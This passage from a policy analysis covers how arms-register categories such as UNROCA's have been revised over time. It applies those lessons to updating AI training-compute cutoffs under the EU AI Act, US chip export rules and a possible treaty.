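A second exercise measures how often officials disagree in good faith. The drafters give officials from several countries the same descriptions of 50 items and ask each official to decide independently which ones count. If two officials disagree on six items, the wording alone produces a 12 percent mismatch, and the drafters can see which phrases caused it. The items should include hard cases such as armed trainers, leased ships and rented chips, since everyone will agree about a main battle tank. Later auditors can use the mismatch rate as a baseline. If real returns differ far more often, the definition is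 probably not the only cause.

Neither exercise can cover a weapon or training method that nobody has thought of yet. The team may also be less inventive than a government with years to prepare, or more willing than any real government to accept awkward arrangements. Publishing the team's full report would give states a list of ways around the rule, so the drafters may want to keep the details confidential until they have closed off the easiest ones.

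## Revising categories once they are in force

Testing a draft can find only the gaps that people can imagine at the time. Armed drones spread after UNROCA's categories were already in use, and Nvidia released the A800 after the United States published its first chip rule. In both cases, officials had to change a definition already in force.

UNROCA's expert groups work by consensus, so one government can block a change the others all want. If the experts agree, the General Assembly endorses their report by resolution. The 2022 group adopted its report on 17 June, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 16th meeting* (2022), and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. An agreed change therefore takes only about six months to pass. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the experts try to agree.

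### What UNROCA has changed

| Year | Change | UN document |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Artillery cutoff falls from 100 mm to 75 mm; portable air-defence missiles join category VII | A/58/274 |
| 2006 | Warship cutoff falls from 750 to 500 tonnes | A/61/261 |
| 2016 | Category IV names armed fixed-wing drones; small arms get a "seven plus one" line on trial | A/71/259 |
| 2019 | The "seven plus one" line becomes permanent | A/74/211 |
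| 2022 | Category V names armed drone helicopters | A/C.1/77/PV.16 |
| 2025 | The General Assembly adapts the scope again | A/80/121 and resolution 80/28 |

Only four of the ten expert reviews between 1994 and 2022 changed any of the seven main categories. The recommendation itself is the best source for the 2016 change, because the foreword and the chair's covering letter both give the wrong category number for combat aircraft.

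Experts began discussing armed drones in 2006 and returned to them in 2009, according to the United Nations. In 2013 they advised states to report armed drones under categories IV and V but left the definitions unchanged. The 2016 group added fixed-wing drones to the definition of category IV, ten years after the discussions began, and drone helicopters were not added until 2022. The 2013 advice was a useful stopgap because states could start reporting their drones before everyone had agreed on the wording.

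Small arms took even longer. Experts first debated them in 2000, and by 2016 some were complaining that successive groups were still discussing the subject. That year's group agreed only to a trial. Mariela Fogante, who chaired the 2019 group, said that making the trial permanent ended almost 19 years of discussion (United Nations, *First Committee, 16th meeting*, 2019). But small arms still did not become a full category, and in 2022 Senegal, India, the United Kingdom and others were asking for one, according to IANSA (2022), a network of groups that campaign against gun violence.

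### Proposals that failed in 2016

| Proposal | Figure that stayed | What the change would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery cutoff of 50 mm or 35 mm | 75 mm | Mainly 60 mm mortars |
| Warship cutoff of 150 tonnes | 500 tonnes | Patrol boats and small submarines |
| A shorter range, or none, for the weapons on small warships | 25 km | Boats with short-range missiles or torpedoes |
| A shorter range, or none, for missiles and rockets | 25 km | Standard Grad rockets and anti-tank missiles |

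The experts passed these proposals on to the next group, but neither the 2019 group nor the 2022 group adopted them. Earlier groups had also put off decisions. The United Nations reports that in 2003 experts could not agree on several other categories, or on giving data on national production and holdings a higher status, and left these questions to the next review. The idea of adding equipment that helps forces travel further or fight more effectively, such as refuelling aircraft, had already come up in 2000.

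Deferral makes it easy for a government to block a change without defending its position in public. The 2016 report mostly introduces arguments with phrases such as "the view was noted" and does not name the governments that made them. Supporters of a lower warship cutoff therefore cannot learn from it which governments they need to persuade or what compromise those governments might accept.

### The arguments over widening

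Fogante said her group asked whether each amendment would make the register more relevant or discourage states from taking part. Opponents of wider categories worry mainly that more paperwork and fewer "nil" returns would reduce participation.

There is only limited evidence for this worry. In 2007, 113 states reported, and about 60 of them (53 percent) filed nil returns. In 2015 only 54 reported, and about 14 of them (26 percent) filed nil returns. The drop in nil returns therefore accounts for about 46 of the 59 missing reports. But the categories did not change between 2006 and 2016, and the last change before the fall in reporting concerned warships of 500 to 750 tonnes, which is unlikely to have deterred states that were buying no major weapons.

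Reports did not fall after the 2022 change either. In 2021, 41 states reported, and UNODA counted 74 in 2023. This is a weak test, since few countries trade armed drone helicopters. A small arms category would affect far more countries, because almost every army buys rifles.

The "seven plus one" formula largely avoids the problem, because UNODA accepts one nil return for the seven main categories and a separate one that also covers small arms. A country that imports only rifles can therefore still file a nil return for major weapons. Some experts also feared that security concerns about small arms would stop certain states from reporting at all. Others replied that governments already left sensitive items out of their returns, and that an incomplete return was better than none.

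Another objection to revising the categories is that other UN bodies reuse them. The Security Council's 2010 arms embargo on Iran, for example, banned sales of the seven types of weapon as the register defines them. If experts later add a drone to category V, a government could argue that the embargo now covers it too. The 2016 experts heard a reply to this objection, which was that the Council could choose one, several or all of the categories for each embargo.

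Russia's delegate repeated this objection in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The delegate did not name an embargo, but UN sanctions on Iran, including the 2010 embargo, had returned a month earlier over Russia's objections.

The Security Council could avoid the uncertainty by stating the date of the definitions it uses, as the Arms Trade Treaty does, but a borrowed list fixed in this way will become outdated.

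Supporters of widening the categories reply that narrow ones also discourage participation. African states often make this argument about small arms. In 2003 the Secretary-General expected the lower artillery cutoff to make the register more relevant, especially in Africa. Seventeen African states reported that year, but none did in 2015.

Covering medium mortars was therefore not enough to keep African governments reporting. Relevance may still matter, since rifles and machine guns still had no category of their own. The UN asked all its members whether the absence of small arms had affected their participation, but between 2013 and 2015 only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union sent their views. Neither side has good evidence about the states that have stopped reporting, which matter most here.

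### The 2025 review

The latest group of experts, which worked in 2024 and 2025, recommended another change of scope in its report, A/80/121. The General Assembly accepted the change in resolution 80/28 on 1 December 2025. Two old disputes ended much as before, with small arms still outside the seven main categories and data on national production and holdings still optional. The resolution's paragraph on scope does not give the new wording, so officials have to look it up in the report.

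In February 2026 UNODA asked for data on transfers made in 2025, but the resolution changing the definition was adopted only in the last few weeks of that year. The request quotes the decision on scope but does not specify whether the new wording applies to transfers made before the resolution. If one state used the old definition and its trading partner used the new one, their returns could differ even if both reported honestly. A resolution that changes a category should specify the first year of data to which the change applies.

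Rolling nil returns create a similar problem. A state that filed one in 2025 may have done so because it planned no transfers under the old definitions. If the new wording covers something the state intends to buy, the return will be out of date before its three years end. UNODA could solve this by asking for a new nil return whenever a category changes.

The next review is due in 2027 and 2028. If it follows the usual timetable, the Assembly would act in December 2028 and the first returns under any new wording would arrive in May 2029. Meanwhile, SIPRI finds that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before.

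### How AI rules change

Governments have given themselves faster ways to revise AI cutoffs. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary for the cutoff to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that to six. Yet the cutoff has not changed since the Act entered into force in August 2024.

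In the United States, BIS writes its own chip rules under existing export-control law. It published the first on 7 October 2022 and the second on 17 October 2023. Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the first rule, so it could sell the chip to China legally for most of the year before the second. BIS then took another 18 months to require a licence for the H20. BIS can also relax its rules quickly, as it did in January 2026 when it opened the way for sales of the H200.

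California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute cutoff itself from 2027.

The table compares several delays with the pace of AI development. For training compute, it uses growth of 4.5 times a year, the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate of four to five times for leading models. For efficiency, it uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months.

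| Delay | Length | Growth in the largest training runs | Compute needed for the same performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest period for objections to a change in the EU cutoff | 6 months | 2 times | 59% |
| First US chip rule to the second | 12 months | 4.5 times | 35% |
| Salisbury poisoning to the new chemical schedules | 27 months | 30 times | 10% |
| One UNROCA review cycle | 36 months | 91 times | 4% |

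Both growth rates come from data that end by 2024, so the table is only a rough guide and may understate the current pace. Even so, if a treaty's members reviewed its training cutoff every three years, the cutoff could be badly out of date before the first review.

The two trends also require opposite corrections. Suppose a treaty starts with a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. After three years at these rates, members would have to raise the cutoff to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP to single out the same few leading developers. To keep covering models as capable as those covered at the start, they would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than the raised cutoff. Members therefore need to agree on the cutoff's purpose before they decide how to update it.

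### Options for a treaty

A treaty could copy UNROCA and require consensus for every change. No member could then complain that others had imposed a new duty on it, which matters if the treaty needs rival governments to take part. But the old definition stays in force while members disagree, so a government that benefits from a gap can keep it open by objecting. The treaty could reduce that advantage by recording which governments object and by letting the other members report the disputed item on a trial basis, as UNROCA members did with small arms.

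Alternatively, members could let a smaller technical body make the changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this for its schedules of chemicals. Its 41-member Executive Council can recommend a change, which passes unless a member of the convention objects within 90 days. If one does, the proposal goes to a conference of all the members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, so one government can delay a change but cannot block it alone.

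Even this procedure is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The new schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning, and the last six of those months were a waiting period required by the convention. An AI treaty could save time by letting its technical staff propose changes themselves and by shortening the wait to 30 days for changes that only add a line to a form.

A technical body is risky because it may raise a cutoff without much public attention. Many of the people who understand AI chips work for the companies that make or buy them, and a higher cutoff can look like a routine update as models grow. If the European Commission raised its cutoff to 10^26 FLOP, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer meet it, even though the model would be as capable as before. Governments may also distrust a body they cannot control, and a member that loses an important decision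 could leave the treaty.

Automatic adjustment removes the need for a decision each time, but the result depends on the formula. Suppose the cutoff is always one-tenth of the largest training run declared in the previous year. If that run grows from 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff rises from 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP no longer has to be declared. A developer could also exempt its smaller models by declaring one very large run.

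A formula based on efficiency has the opposite problem, because it could lower the cutoff too far. If the cutoff halved every eight months, it would fall from 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in four years, and the register could fill up with ordinary models from small companies. The efficiency estimate is also uncertain, and members with different interests would argue over which study to use.

Finally, a category could expire after a set period unless members renew it. A deadline forces governments to look at the definition again, but it also lets each of them demand concessions in an unrelated dispute. If they fail to agree, the register loses the whole category. Halving the cutoff at the deadline instead of ending the category is safer, because a government that wants to keep the current cutoff then has to negotiate.

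These methods can be combined so that adding items is easier than removing them. The technical body could add chip models or lower a cutoff unless, say, a third of the members objected within 90 days. Raising a cutoff or deleting a category would need a vote of all the members, after the body had published a list of the items that would drop out. Items already on the register would stay there for at least three years after such a vote. Some governments would probably refuse a rule that makes it easier to expand their duties than to reduce them. They might be more willing to accept it if it limited how far the body could lower a cutoff each year.

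Any change also breaks the series of figures that other governments use to spot a build-up. Suppose a treaty lowers its cutoff for clusters from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, and a state's declared total rises from 400,000 to 520,000. Its neighbours cannot tell whether the state bought 120,000 more or declared smaller clusters it already had. If states report under both definitions for one year, and the total under the old one is still 400,000, they will know the increase came from the new definition.
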